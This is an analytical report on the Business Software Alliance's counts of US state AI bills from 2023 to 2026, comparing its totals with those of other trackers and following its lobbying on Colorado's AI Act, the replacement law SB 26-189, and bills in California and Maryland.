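# BSA's counts of US state AI bills and its lobbying on state AI law, 2023 to 2026

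## BSA and its first count of state AI bills, to the end of 2023

The Business Software Alliance (BSA) is a Washington trade association of companies that sell software to other companies. Since 2023 it has counted the bills on artificial intelligence (AI) in US state legislatures and published the totals. Its staff have also lobbied state lawmakers on many of those bills. Throughout, BSA has argued that one national law would be better than a different law in each state. Reporters and law firms have quoted its counts as evidence of a surge in state lawmaking.

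For more than a decade the association called itself "BSA | The Software Alliance", and its publications from 2023 carry that name. BSA (2025) announced in January 2025 that it was returning to its original name, saying that this made its focus on business software clearer. BSA also continues its older work of warning businesses about the risks of using unlicensed software.

Victoria Espinel has been BSA's chief executive since 2013. *Testimony of Victoria Espinel* (Espinel, 2023), given to a Senate subcommittee in September 2023, lists 39 members, including Adobe, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle, Salesforce, SAP, Workday and Zoom. OpenAI joined in July 2024, according to *BSA Announces OpenAI as Newest Member* (Chon, 2024). When five more companies joined in late 2025, BSA gave board seats to the chief lawyers of four of them (BSA, 2025). By July 2026, it had 44 members (BSA, 2026).

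These companies all sell products that others use. A bank buys software that sorts loan applications, or an employer buys software that ranks job applicants. A state law on AI in lending or hiring exists to protect the applicants, who deal with the bank or the employer and may never learn who the vendor is. Lawmakers have to decide what the vendor and its customer each owe the applicants, and their decision matters a great deal to BSA's members. In *Testimony of Victoria Espinel*, given to a House subcommittee in October, Espinel (2023) objected to the civil rights section of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a federal bill that a House committee had approved the year before. Espinel argued that the section could make a software vendor responsible for discriminatory decisions by its customers, even if the vendor had no way of knowing what data went into which decision.

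In March 2023, BSA's *AI Developers and Deployers* defined a developer as a company that designs, codes or produces an AI system, and a deployer as a company that uses one. In the bank example, the software firm is the developer and the bank is the deployer. A company that builds a system and runs it on its own platforms is both. The terms "consequential decision" and "impact assessment" also recur in the state bills. A consequential decision is one that strongly affects a person's life, and Espinel wanted Congress to define it as a decision on housing, employment, credit, education, health care, insurance or access to places open to the public. AI that makes or helps make such decisions is usually called high-risk AI. An impact assessment is a documented review of what a system is for, what data it uses, what could go wrong and what the company has done about it.

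### Bills, laws and preemption

A state bill begins when a legislator introduces, or formally files, it. A committee may then amend it, approve it or never bring it to a vote, and many bills go no further. If the committee and then the full chamber approve it, the bill goes through much the same steps in the other chamber (Nebraska has only one). Once both chambers have passed the same text, the governor can sign it into law or veto it. Introducing a bill takes little effort, so the number of bills introduced is a fair measure of legislators' interest in a subject but a poor guide to how much new law companies will have to obey.

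Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law prevails over a state law that conflicts with it, and Congress may also bar the states from regulating a subject, either entirely or on specific points. This is called federal preemption. Congress can also pass a national law that sets a minimum and leaves the states free to be stricter, so a group can want a national law without wanting preemption. The business groups that lobbied on privacy wanted both.

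### The privacy precedent

California passed the first comprehensive state privacy law in 2018, according to the International Association of Privacy Professionals' *US State Comprehensive Privacy Laws Report*. In response, 51 chief executives of large companies asked Congress to pass a national privacy law as soon as possible, in a September 2019 letter published by their association, the Business Roundtable (2019). The group's proposed framework would have overridden state and local laws on collecting, using and sharing personal data, according to Inside Privacy's *Business Roundtable Proposes Framework for Consumer Privacy Legislation*. The executives warned of "a patchwork of inconsistent state laws", as quoted in MediaPost's *AT&T, Comcast, Amazon And Others Ask Congress To Override State Privacy Laws*, and the industry has used "patchwork" to describe differing state laws ever since.

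Joe Hoelscher, a lawyer whose firm handles privacy issues in child welfare cases, told the Washington Examiner in *CEOs want a national privacy law* that the executives wanted to override state laws because those laws held them accountable. He thought the state laws passed so far caused little trouble for companies that already followed good practice, though a uniform law would make compliance somewhat easier.

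Congress did not act, and business groups wrote to it again in January 2022, after Virginia and Colorado had passed their own privacy laws. Euronews (2022) reported that lawmakers broadly agreed the country needed a privacy law but disagreed about how tough it should be and, above all, whether it should preempt state laws. In June 2024 a coalition of more than 20 lobbying groups was still asking for full preemption, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trade Groups Urge Congress to Beef Up Federal Data Privacy Power* (2024).

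According to IAPP's *US State Comprehensive Privacy Laws Report* (2024), state legislatures considered 2 comprehensive privacy bills in 2018, 29 in 2021, and 59 each in 2022 and 2023. They enacted no more than two a year until 2023, when they enacted seven. BSA's *States Leverage Existing Models of Privacy Legislation* (2023) put that year's total at eight, bringing the number of states with such laws to 13. The counts probably differ because of Florida, whose law applies mainly to very large companies and which some trackers therefore leave out.

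On September 27, 2023, Craig Albright, BSA's vice president for US government relations, told reporters on a call, "We've seen this movie before." Mitchell (2023), in *BSA Announces 440% Increase in State AI Legislation in 2023*, reported that Albright thought many national business groups had made a mistake by putting their effort into a federal privacy law, which they failed to get, while state laws multiplied. On AI, BSA would instead ask state legislators to pass bills and work with them on the wording. This changed BSA's tactics more than its aims, since it also kept pressing for federal legislation. Three weeks after the call, Espinel asked the House subcommittee for federal privacy and AI laws in the same testimony.

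### The count of September 2023

BSA's first count prompted the call. BSA (2023) announced that lawmakers had introduced 440% more AI-related bills so far in 2023 than in all of 2022. The release counted "over 190" bills in 31 states. Press reports and the law firm Akin gave the exact figure as 191. Akin's note, *BSA The Software Alliance Released State AI Legislation Summary* (2023), is dated six days before BSA's release.

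According to Klar and Shapero (2023), who covered the analysis for The Hill, 29 of the 191 bills (15%) passed at least one chamber and 14 (7%) became law. About half of the bills that passed one chamber were therefore enacted. The 14 laws came from nine states, some under Democratic and some under Republican control: Connecticut, Florida, Illinois, Louisiana, Minnesota, Montana, Texas, Virginia and Washington. Klar and Shapero separately mention California legislation ordering a survey of the state's own use of high-risk AI.

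An increase of 440% means that the 2023 figure of 191 bills was 5.4 times the 2022 figure, which was therefore about 35. State legislators introduced about 156 more AI bills in 2023 than in 2022. That is a large increase, but the percentage is so high partly because the 2022 figure was so small. A small change in that figure would also change the percentage considerably. If BSA had found 50 bills in 2022 instead of 35, the increase would have been 282%. BSA also said that 2023 had brought more bills than the previous two years combined, but this adds little, because with only 35 bills in 2022 it would be true for any 2021 total up to about 155.

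Bills on deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI) were the largest single group, at 43. BSA reported that deepfake bills had risen by 50% over 2022 and that 16% of them became law. That is about 7 bills, probably half of the 14 enacted. But a 50% rise to 43 implies about 29 deepfake bills in 2022, out of a total of only about 35. Bills on all other AI subjects would then have risen from about 6 to 148 in a single year. That is possible but odd, and BSA's list for 2022 may have been less complete than its list for 2023, in which case the 440% overall rise is too high.

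Even so, the surge was real. *The State of State AI Laws* (2023), published the month before by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group that does not speak for the software industry, broadly agreed, describing more proposed AI laws than in any earlier session. BSA's next count, which Axios published in *States are introducing 50 AI-related bills per week* (2024), showed 67 bills already filed by early February 2023, nearly twice the implied total for all of 2022.

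What counted as an AI bill matters more than the percentage. BSA included:

- bills on particular uses of AI
- general frameworks for governing it
- inventories of the AI that a state already uses
- task forces and committees
- police use of AI
- other use by state governments

The count gave a bill to set up a study committee the same weight as a bill to regulate every employer in the state. Several of these categories concern what the government does, and would affect a software company only as a supplier, if at all. Klar and Shapero give two other subtotals, 14 bills on AI in employment and 4 on generative AI, which produces text or images. There were a third as many employment bills as deepfake bills, though the employment bills are much closer to the business of a company like Workday, which sells personnel software.

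BSA nonetheless concluded that the states might be about to write the country's next comprehensive rules for AI. This forecast rested more on the privacy precedent than on the count. The release named five states (California, Massachusetts, New York, New Jersey and Washington) that were considering impact assessments for some kinds of AI, but none that had enacted a general AI law.

### What BSA asked of the states

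In the same release, BSA said its lobbyists were telling state officials that laws should give developers and deployers separate duties, regulate according to risk, and require impact assessments. BSA had already described this kind of regulation in some detail.

BSA wanted separate duties for developers and deployers because they know different things about a system. A developer can describe the training data and the tests the system passed before sale, but generally cannot see what a customer does with it afterwards. A deployer such as a bank knows whether a loan officer checks the results and whether applicants complain. BSA wanted the developer to record the system's intended purpose, its known limitations, an overview of the training data and a summary of the testing. The deployer would record its own purpose in using the system, the notices it gives to the people affected, and how it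 monitors the system. Both would record the known and likely high risks and what they had done to reduce them. BSA modelled this division on privacy law, which commonly separates the company that decides why and how to process personal data from the contractor that processes it on instructions.

This division suits companies that sell to other businesses, since the customer is responsible for the notices and the monitoring. Developers still have duties, though, and an example in Espinel's Senate testimony is a good argument for that. Hospitals had relied on a widely used algorithm to identify patients who needed urgent care. It used past spending on a patient's health care to estimate how ill the patient was. Black patients had historically had less access to care, so it gave them lower risk scores than similarly sick white patients. The fault lay in the choice of what to predict, which is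 a design decision, so it would have been present in the product when a hospital bought it.

BSA wanted legislators to place new duties on high-risk software, such as a program that determines whether someone gets a job, a home or insurance, but not on everyday software, such as a program that predicts which font a document needs. Espinel used the word "determines" to describe high-risk systems to both chambers of Congress. In BSA's own example, the developer's software sorts loan applications and the bank decides which to approve, so whether the software "determines" anything is open to argument. A law that also covered AI that merely helps a person decide would apply to far more of what BSA's members sell.

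Impact assessments were the most concrete of BSA's requests. *Impact Assessments*, from August 2023, listed their purposes as identifying a system's risks, estimating how much harm it could do, and documenting the steps taken against those risks. Espinel counted three state privacy laws that already required something similar for activities such as targeted advertising and seven more that soon would, so many companies would have a process to adapt. BSA said less about who could read the results. Espinel proposed to Congress that companies certify their own compliance. The Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer protection agency, would be able to see the assessments during an investigation, while the public would learn only that they existed.

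Matthew Lenz, BSA's senior director of state advocacy, said in the release that a strong national law on high-risk AI was "the best way" for the country to benefit from the technology, and added that states were already acting. BSA did not call on Congress to override state AI laws in the release, but did so explicitly in later years.

Two days later, on September 29, BSA presented its requests to the National Conference of State Legislatures, which serves lawmakers and their staff in every state. BSA's slides, *AI Snapshot* (2023), covered the distinct roles of developers and deployers, then risk management programs, then impact assessments and their origins in privacy law. None of the slide titles mentioned a national law. The last slide listed the email addresses of Lenz and of Kate Goodloe, a managing director for policy, for legislators who wanted to follow up.

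## BSA's counts from 2024 on, compared with other trackers

BSA gave its next count exclusively to Axios in February 2024, early in that year's legislative sessions. As of February 7, BSA had found 407 AI bills in more than 40 states, up from 67 a year earlier. Legislators had introduced 211 of them in January, or about 50 a week. New York had the most bills (65), followed by California (29), Tennessee (28), Illinois (27) and New Jersey (25). Nearly half of the bills dealt with deepfakes, and 33 states had bills on AI in elections.

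That is a sixfold rise in a year, but many of the 407 bills were probably not new. January's 211 bills, plus a week of February at the same pace, total about 260. Legislators must have filed the other 150 or so before January, some of them probably in 2023. Most states run two-year sessions that begin in odd-numbered years, according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, a page by MultiState, a firm that tracks state bills for clients. In about half of those states, unfinished bills carry over to the second year. In February 2023 the sessions had just begun, so few bills had carried over. Even so, 260 new bills would be nearly four times the 67 of a year earlier.

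### The full count for 2024

BSA's *2025 State AI Wave Building After 700 Bills in 2024* (2024), released on October 22, counted "almost 700" bills over almost the whole year. Jenkins (2024) reported the exact figure, 693, in *BSA Predicts Steady Stream of State AI Legislation in 2025* for Pluribus News. The bills came from 45 states. Montana, Nevada, North Dakota and Texas held no session that year, and Arkansas was the only other state without an AI bill.

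Of the 693 bills, 113 became law and 77 more passed one chamber. BSA described the share that became law as "just under 20 percent", but 113 of 693 is 16.3%. That was more than double the 7% in BSA's count for 2023. In the release, BSA also compared the new total with 191 bills "in 2023", without mentioning that the earlier count stopped in September. This probably makes little difference, since MultiState found fewer than 200 bills in all of 2023.

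After February 7, the pace fell from 50 bills a week to about 8, and BSA's total had grown by 286 by its October release. On October 15, Bloomberg Law's *AI Measures Expected at Forefront for State Legislatures in 2025* (2024) still reported, citing BSA, that states had introduced "at least 407" AI bills that year. This was true, but the figure was eight months old and left out about two-fifths of the bills in BSA's October total.

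The main subjects BSA named were high-risk uses of AI, digital replicas (AI imitations of a real person's voice or appearance), deepfakes, and government use of AI. It did not say how many bills fell under each. BSA expected legislators to return to all four in 2025. It was watching most closely for bills on high-risk AI in Connecticut, Texas and California. Albright told Jenkins that he expected the wave of legislation to "continue to build".

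BSA said only that it counted the bills by combining its own tracking with outside tracking platforms. Readers cannot reproduce the total because the release did not name the platforms, give the search terms or list the bills. The release also did not explain whether identical bills filed in both chambers counted once or twice, or whether bills held over from 2023 counted again in 2024.

BSA's 2024 count can still be compared with that of MultiState, which counted 635 bills introduced and 99 enacted, also in 45 states. BSA's figures are 9% higher for bills introduced and 14% higher for bills enacted, and the share enacted is almost the same (16.3% for BSA, 15.6% for MultiState). This makes a gross error by BSA unlikely, unless MultiState was one of the outside platforms BSA used.

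### BSA on the 2025 session

BSA appears to have published no total for 2025 or 2026. In May 2025, Albright told Pluribus News that the number of bills had risen, as he had predicted, but that the politics and economics of regulating AI had changed. Jenkins (2025), in *Increased Wave in State AI Legislation*, quoted him as saying that the 2024 election had "emboldened" opponents of regulation. Albright added that officials feared economic harm if they moved too fast.

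In October, Albright told StateScoop that the year's bills had proved BSA's forecast right. He also said that anything containing the term "AI" could count as AI legislation (Quinlan, 2025, *BSA SVP US Government Relations Craig Albright Highlights 2025 AI Bill Surge*). He was speaking generally and may not have meant BSA's own counting rule, but the caution is significant because the press had been quoting BSA's totals for two years. Quinlan added that, judging by laws passed, the wave had not yet arrived. MultiState's figures partly support this, since the number of bills rose by 90% from 2024 to 2025 while the number of laws rose by 45%.

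### Other trackers

Several organizations published totals for 2025. MultiState uses a broad definition that includes study committees, facial recognition, driverless cars and budget items that promote AI education. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) and Vanderbilt University's AI Law Lab also count broadly. *Debunking The Deregulators* (Winters and Weiland, 2025), written for the Consumer Federation of America, used the Vanderbilt data to argue that states had passed very few AI laws.

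The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a nonprofit that works on data policy, wanted to know which bills could affect private companies that develop or use AI. Gluck, Do and Rice (2025), in *The State of State AI*, therefore left out bills that mention AI only in passing, changes to criminal law, and bills on subjects such as elections, housing and public education. They kept bills on government use of AI that would probably bind the government's suppliers. IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, had a still narrower tracker, which Winters and Weiland describe as limited to generally applicable bills that cover private organizations.

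The totals for 2026 are less settled. Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026) cited NCSL's tracker in March. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), from the startup advocacy group Engine, gave the highest figure, more than 1,500 bills, but did not name the tracker it used. In June, Justine Gluck of FPF told Fortune (2026) that states had introduced more bills than in 2025.

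Carried-over bills again complicate the counts in 2026. JD Supra's *Key Takeaways on Proposed State AI and Privacy Laws* (2026) counted 300 AI bills by February 1, but warned that many states had carried bills over from 2025. IAPP (2026) cited estimates of at least 240 newly introduced bills by the same date, in addition to those carried over.

The most recent survey comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), another technology trade group. Jones (2026) announced it on December 1 in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, which says that nearly every state with a session in 2026 introduced AI legislation but gives no total.

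New York University's Center on Technology Policy counts enacted laws, not bills. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, by the center's director, Babwah Brennen (2026), reports that states had enacted slightly fewer new AI laws by July 1 than the 121 enacted by the same date in 2025. The number of states that had enacted any fell from 39 to 29. So states probably introduced more bills in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier but enacted fewer laws.

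| Year | Tracker | Bills introduced | Bills enacted | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | BSA | 693 | 113 | "AI-related" bills; no published rule |
| 2024 | MultiState | 635 | 99 | Broad, including study committees, budget items and driverless cars |
| 2025 | MultiState | 1,208 | 144 or 145 | Same |
| 2025 | NCSL, in Gluck and colleagues | 1,033 | Not given | Broad, including elections, education and criminal law |
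| 2025, to August 11 | Vanderbilt, in Winters and Weiland | 1,065 (active) | 219 | Broad |
| 2025, to autumn | FPF, in Gluck and colleagues | 210 | 20 (11 signed, 9 awaiting governors) | Bills that could directly or indirectly affect private companies |
| 2025, to July | IAPP, in Winters and Weiland | 56 | 6 | Generally applicable bills on private organizations |
| 2025 | New York University, in Babwah Brennen | Not given | 159 | AI laws, without data center laws |
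| 2026, to March 20 | NCSL, in Free State Foundation | Over 800 | Not given | Broad |
| 2026, to about June | Engine | Over 1,500 | Not given | "AI-related" bills; tracker not named |
| 2026, to July 1 | New York University, in Babwah Brennen | Not given | 109 | AI laws, without data center laws |
| 2026 | CCIA, in Jones | Not given | Not given | AI legislation in nearly every state in session |

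### Why the totals differ

The broad totals for 2025 are five to six times FPF's, mostly because FPF was measuring something different. Gluck and colleagues also sorted NCSL's bills and found that only 30.1% set obligations for industry. Their chart shows 295 bills with such obligations and 685 without, for a total of 980, so it omits 53 of the 1,033. Of FPF's own 210 bills, 76.2%, or about 160, set obligations for industry. Counting only bills with such obligations, the lists have about 300 and 160, which narrows the gap from fivefold to less than twofold.

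A label such as "private sector" doesn't show whether a bill sets obligations. According to IAPP, NCSL tracked 589 private-sector AI bills in 2025, up from 86 in 2023. The 2025 count is twice the number of bills in NCSL's list that Gluck and colleagues found to set obligations. The 589 include bills from Washington, D.C., and two territories, but the difference is probably due mainly to bills that concern private companies without requiring anything of them.

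Counts also depend on search terms. In *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, a study by the American Civil Liberties Union and Brown University, Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2026) give the example of an Arizona bill on pornography that mentions facial recognition once. A simple keyword search would count it. A search for "artificial intelligence" alone would miss a bill devoted to facial recognition that never uses the phrase. Pham and colleagues kept a bill if it mentioned artificial intelligence or automated decisions, or if it used enough related terms for its length. They dropped about 89 budget bills, a type that MultiState includes when the money promotes AI. This left 1,564 state bills from January 2023 to mid-April 2025.

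In New York, two legislators often file matching bills, one in each chamber, to produce a single law. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) says the firm counts such a pair as two bills introduced but one enacted. New York has more AI bills than any other state in both BSA's February 2024 count and the data of Pham and colleagues, so this rule noticeably raises the total and lowers the share that appears to succeed. Some totals also include federal bills. The often-quoted figure of more than 1,000 AI bills in the first five months of 2025 includes them, according to the R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*.

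The trackers' counts of enacted laws also differ. Vanderbilt had counted 219 for 2025 by August, while MultiState counted 144 for the whole year. FPF's 20 "enacted" bills include nine that had passed both chambers and were waiting for a governor's signature. At least one of the nine, a California bill on children's use of chatbots, never became law because the governor vetoed it.

### What a bill count says about the burden on companies

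White House AI adviser David Sacks has cited 1,200 state AI bills while complaining of fifty states going in fifty directions, according to the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group that disputes his argument. That is about how many bills were introduced in 2025, but far more than the number companies have to obey.

MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* sorted the year's 144 new laws by whom they bind. The largest group, 67 laws, deals with deepfakes, mostly by punishing people who make or spread them. Another 27 laws require nothing of anyone; for example, they set up study committees or allow tests of driverless cars. A further 22 bind only public bodies. The remaining 28 laws, 2.3% of the 1,208 bills introduced, place specific duties on private developers or deployers. In November, MultiState analyzed the first 26 of these and classed only five as broad. The rest covered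 a single field or use, such as health insurance decisions or companion chatbots.

The bills that fail also vary in what they would do. About 30% of the bills that Pham and colleagues collected would mainly have set up task forces. Pham and colleagues put 288 of the state bills, or 18%, in the group closest to BSA's concerns, which would require things like impact assessments, audits and notices for high-risk AI. A University of Florida project that mapped the 2025 bills found that the largest group, a fifth of the total, was about government's own use of AI, according to AEI, a Washington think tank.

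Winters and Weiland also point out that about 1,000 AI bills are only 0.4% of the nearly 250,000 bills state legislators introduce in a year. This argument is weaker than their others, because a single law can matter a great deal. Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI, which BSA called the first comprehensive one in the country, was one of the 113 laws in BSA's count. Bill counts can also understate the burden, because they leave out regulations. In 2025 California's privacy agency and New Jersey's attorney general were writing rules on automated decisions under existing privacy laws.

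The total also doesn't measure how much state laws differ, which determines whether they amount to a patchwork. When BSA released its February 2024 count, Lenz told Axios that much of the deepfake language was similar across states and that BSA was seeing "a lot of coordination". Nearly identical bans in forty states would add forty to the count, but a company could probably comply with all of them under one policy. Contradictory rules on hiring software in two states would add only two, yet could cause an employer far more trouble.

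Pham and colleagues tried to measure similarity by searching their collection for bills that shared at least ten sentences with any of three model bills, one of them reportedly written by Workday, a BSA member. They found only a handful a year. This count is weak evidence about whether the laws conflict, because legislators can impose the same duty in different words. To measure conflict, someone would have to compare the laws duty by duty.

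The number of bills introduced indicates how much work BSA's lobbyists have. They have to read each bill that might affect members and decide whether to support it, oppose it or ask for changes, usually before anyone knows which bills will pass.

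## Lobbying in state legislatures, 2024 to 2026

BSA does much of its state lobbying in writing. Its policy staff write to committees about to consider a bill, testify at hearings, and comment on the rules agencies draft after a bill becomes law. Albright makes many of the same points to the press. Between mid-January and early May 2025, BSA published at least eleven letters and one piece of testimony on nine AI bills in California, Maryland, Texas, Virginia and Washington. The pace was similar a year later. BSA wrote about California's AB 1898 on May 7, 2026, and about S 1169A, the New York Artificial Intelligence Act, on May 20. Earlier that month, it had sent two letters in two days about a Colorado bill.

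BSA's letters to the states are much alike. They propose the same definitions, which BSA wants the states to share. *Assembly Bill 1018 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), addressed to a California committee, shares whole paragraphs with *Significant Concerns with Liability Regime in SB 827* (2026), which went to a Maryland committee seven months later. In both, BSA says it prefers a single national law but accepts that the states are leading on AI, as they did on privacy. The California letter also proposes to define a deployer as an entity doing business in "the Commonwealth", a term that fits Virginia but not California. BSA had written twice about a Virginia bill that winter, so it probably carried the definition over.

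### Colorado's 2024 AI Act

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI Act, SB 24-205, in May 2024, though IAPP reported that he did so with some hesitancy. The Act required developers and deployers of high-risk AI to use reasonable care to protect people from unlawful discrimination by AI systems. Deployers also had to run risk management programs and complete impact assessments. These requirements were close to what BSA had been requesting since 2023. BSA presumably disliked two other parts of the Act, the disclosures to the attorney general and some of the developers' paperwork, because it later welcomed their removal.

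A state panel of experts then recommended changes. In the last days of the 2025 session, senators including the Act's original sponsor introduced amendments that would have softened its requirements and given companies more time to comply, with small companies getting the most. The session ended before a vote. In a special session that August, legislators changed only the start date, from February 1 to June 30, 2026.

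The law never reached that stage. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged it in federal court, which temporarily blocked its enforcement on April 27, 2026 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Attorney General Phil Weiser confirmed he would not enforce it that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. Legislators therefore had strong reasons to replace the Act regardless of BSA's position.

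### The replacement, SB 26-189

The replacement bill dropped the duty of care, the risk management programs and the impact assessments. It regulates automated decision-making technology (ADMT) mainly through notices. A deployer must tell people that it uses ADMT in a consequential decision. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to describe to them the decision and the technology's role in it. That person can correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider the decision, so far as this is "commercially reasonable". The developer must give its customers instructions for using the system and a description of its intended uses, training data and known limitations.

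BSA objected strongly to the bill, even though it would have made the law lighter. Albright said in BSA's *CO AI Law Revisions Raise Significant Concerns* (2026), published on May 4, that the bill would broaden the law's scope, disrupt existing contracts between developers and deployers, and make developers responsible for decisions outside their control. BSA's *Significant Concerns with Liability Regime and Definitions in SB 189* (2026), a letter sent to a Senate committee the next day, discussed scope and liability in more detail. On May 6 BSA sent almost the same letter to the Appropriations Committee, whose chair and vice chair both eventually sponsored the bill.

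BSA had a reasonable argument about the bill's scope. The 2024 Act dealt with AI systems, while the new definition covers any technology that processes personal data and computes an output used to guide a decision about an individual, whether or not it involves AI. The bill lists exceptions, such as calculators, spell-checkers and simple spreadsheets, but a traditional statistical credit score could well be covered. BSA asked for changes to six definitions: ADMT, covered ADMT, consequential decision, materially influence, deployer and developer.

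The bigger dispute was over liability. Suppose a bank buys software to sort loan applications, uses it exactly as the vendor advertised, and rejects people in a way that breaks Colorado's anti-discrimination law. Under the bill, a court could hold both companies liable and would divide the fault between them. If the bank had used the software to screen job applicants, a purpose the vendor never offered it for, the vendor would not be liable under this section of the bill.

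BSA replied, as it had in 2023, that a vendor often cannot know how its customer reached a decision. This is true of much that happens after a sale. But Albright's phrase about decisions outside developers' control overstates the problem, because the bill already excused vendors from liability for uses they had not intended or marketed, and otherwise based their liability on their share of the fault. Some faults also lie in the design, as with the hospital algorithm that Espinel described to the Senate. The better argument for BSA is that a blameless vendor might still have to pay to defend itself in court.

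BSA recommended clear obligations for each type of company instead of this scheme. It also spoke well of a duty of care, especially one with a list of steps a company can take to meet it. The 2024 Act, which Colorado was about to repeal, worked roughly this way.

The complaint about contracts concerned indemnity clauses, in which one company promises to cover another's legal costs and damages. A vendor can use one to pass the risk of discrimination claims to its customers, or a large customer can push the risk onto a small vendor. The bill voided these clauses where they would cover a company's own discriminatory acts or omissions, though companies can still insure themselves. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) thought the change called for an immediate review of AI vendor contracts.

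Polis signed the bill on May 14, ten days after Albright's statement. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* describes broad bipartisan support for it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it.

BSA got almost nothing that it had asked for in May. The signed act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), keeps the introduced bill's wording for all six definitions. It also keeps the ban on indemnity clauses and leaves developers liable on the same terms. In the liability section, senators changed only a reference to violations of "other law", which became "existing law", as the amended version from the Colorado General Assembly shows. This makes it a little clearer that the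 act adds no new kind of discrimination claim. The change may have been meant to calm critics of a "new" liability regime, but no evidence links it to BSA.

The bill already had the features that BSA did welcome before BSA wrote. It also already had enforcement by the attorney general alone, which BSA regularly requests. That limit covers the notices, records and consumer rights, but someone with a discrimination claim can still sue under the older laws. For the first few years, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before going to court, though not if the company acted knowingly or repeatedly.

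### What "materially influence" decides

The act allows the attorney general to issue rules clarifying what "materially influence" means, with examples and presumptions. On July 13 BSA sent its suggestions for the rules in *Pre-Rulemaking Considerations for the Automated Decision-Making Technology (Senate Bill 26-189)* (2026). By then BSA supported the act's "overarching goals". It returned to the definitions but did not raise liability again.

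The act covers a system only if its output materially influences a consequential decision. To do so, the output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying" or otherwise meaningfully altering how someone makes the decision. BSA wanted the rules to state that ranking or scoring is not enough by itself, and that an output counts only if the deployer relied on it and it altered the outcome.

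BSA gave the example of a tool that routes a contract to the right person in a company, summarizes the main terms and tracks the review. It argued, reasonably, that the act should not cover such a tool, but the act already seems to exclude it. The act has an exception for tools that people use solely to summarize, organize or route information for human review, and a contract between two businesses is not a decision about a consumer.

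A harder case is a tool that scores 200 job applicants. If the hiring manager reads only the top 20 applications, the tool has in effect rejected the other 180, and the act covers it on any reading. If the manager instead reads all 200 with the scores on the screen and later says the scores made no difference, the employer could argue, on BSA's reading, that the act does not apply and that it owes the applicants no notice. The applicants could hardly prove otherwise, since they might not know the tool existed. On a broader reading, the act still applies because the scores altered how the manager made the decision. The wording allows either reading, so the rules could matter a great deal.

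BSA also wanted the rules to interpret "materially influence" in line with California's privacy regulations, which cover technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making. This would go much further than clarifying the term, because a manager who reads every application and makes up their own mind has not been replaced, so the scoring tool would probably be exempt. The request also fits badly with BSA's acceptance, elsewhere in its comments, that a tool intended to "assist in making" a consequential decision should not benefit from the exception for human review. And an attorney general cannot rewrite a statute when interpreting it, and this statute covers any factor that is more than trivial.

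BSA's other main worry was general-purpose AI. The act defines a covered system by how it is used, so a company that sells a general-purpose chatbot could become a "developer" when a customer uses it to rank job applicants. Several BSA members, including OpenAI, sell such tools. BSA suggested limiting the term "developer" to companies whose products are intended or contracted for consequential decisions. The practical risk looks modest because the act already ties paperwork and liability to the uses a developer intended or marketed, but the label alone could worry a company's lawyers.

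The act requires rules on the notices and on consumers' rights by January 1, 2027. Rules on the definition are optional.

### Consistency without a federal law

The reference to California is typical of how BSA tries to limit what the industry calls a patchwork of state laws while there is no national one. It asks each state to use shared definitions, follow rules that another state has already made, and refer to the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and reducing the risks of AI systems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, wrote the framework. Many companies already use it, so a state that accepts it adds little to their work. Texas has partly taken this approach. According to IAPP, its 2025 AI law protects a company that finds its own violation through internal review, provided that the company's risk program substantially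 follows NIST's guidance for generative AI or a similar framework.

BSA recommends that states agree on the narrower rule, which favors industry, though they could also agree by all adopting the strictest one. It asked Colorado to move toward California's definition, not the reverse. It had also tried to shape the California rules while they were still in draft, through its *Comments on Revised Proposed Regulations* (2025), which welcomed many of the changes already made.

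Many legislators want consistency too. Connecticut state senator James Maroney, whose privacy law became a model for other states, convened lawmakers from many states to seek similar consistency in AI law. The results in 2025 were poor. Virginia's legislature passed HB 2094, a lighter version of the Colorado Act, but the governor vetoed it. Maroney's bill, which went further than Colorado's, passed the Connecticut Senate but never reached a vote in the House.

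### AB 1018 in California and SB 827 in Maryland

California's AB 1018, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have required developers to evaluate how well and how fairly their decision systems performed, including some systems already on the market, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Developers would also have had to hire outside auditors. BSA opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. In an August 2025 letter, it asked them to replace the audits with risk management programs and impact assessments, arguing that no professional body certifies AI auditors and that audits could expose trade secrets and personal data. These are fair concerns about a young profession, though New York City already requires employers to audit their hiring algorithms.

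BSA also proposed narrowing the bill by defining high-risk AI as a system intended for "making" consequential decisions. An existing California law on the state's own systems has a broader test, which covers those that "assist or replace human discretionary decisions". If the bill used BSA's definition, a hiring tool that only advises could be high-risk when a state agency uses it but not when a private employer does.

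Albright told the San Francisco Examiner that the bill could apply to harmless software, such as a tool that helps doctors schedule appointments. He added that several companies may modify a system before it reaches its final user, yet its first developer would have to do much of the testing. He also complained to StateScoop about vague terms, such as a reference to tools that "assist human decision making". BSA republished both articles.

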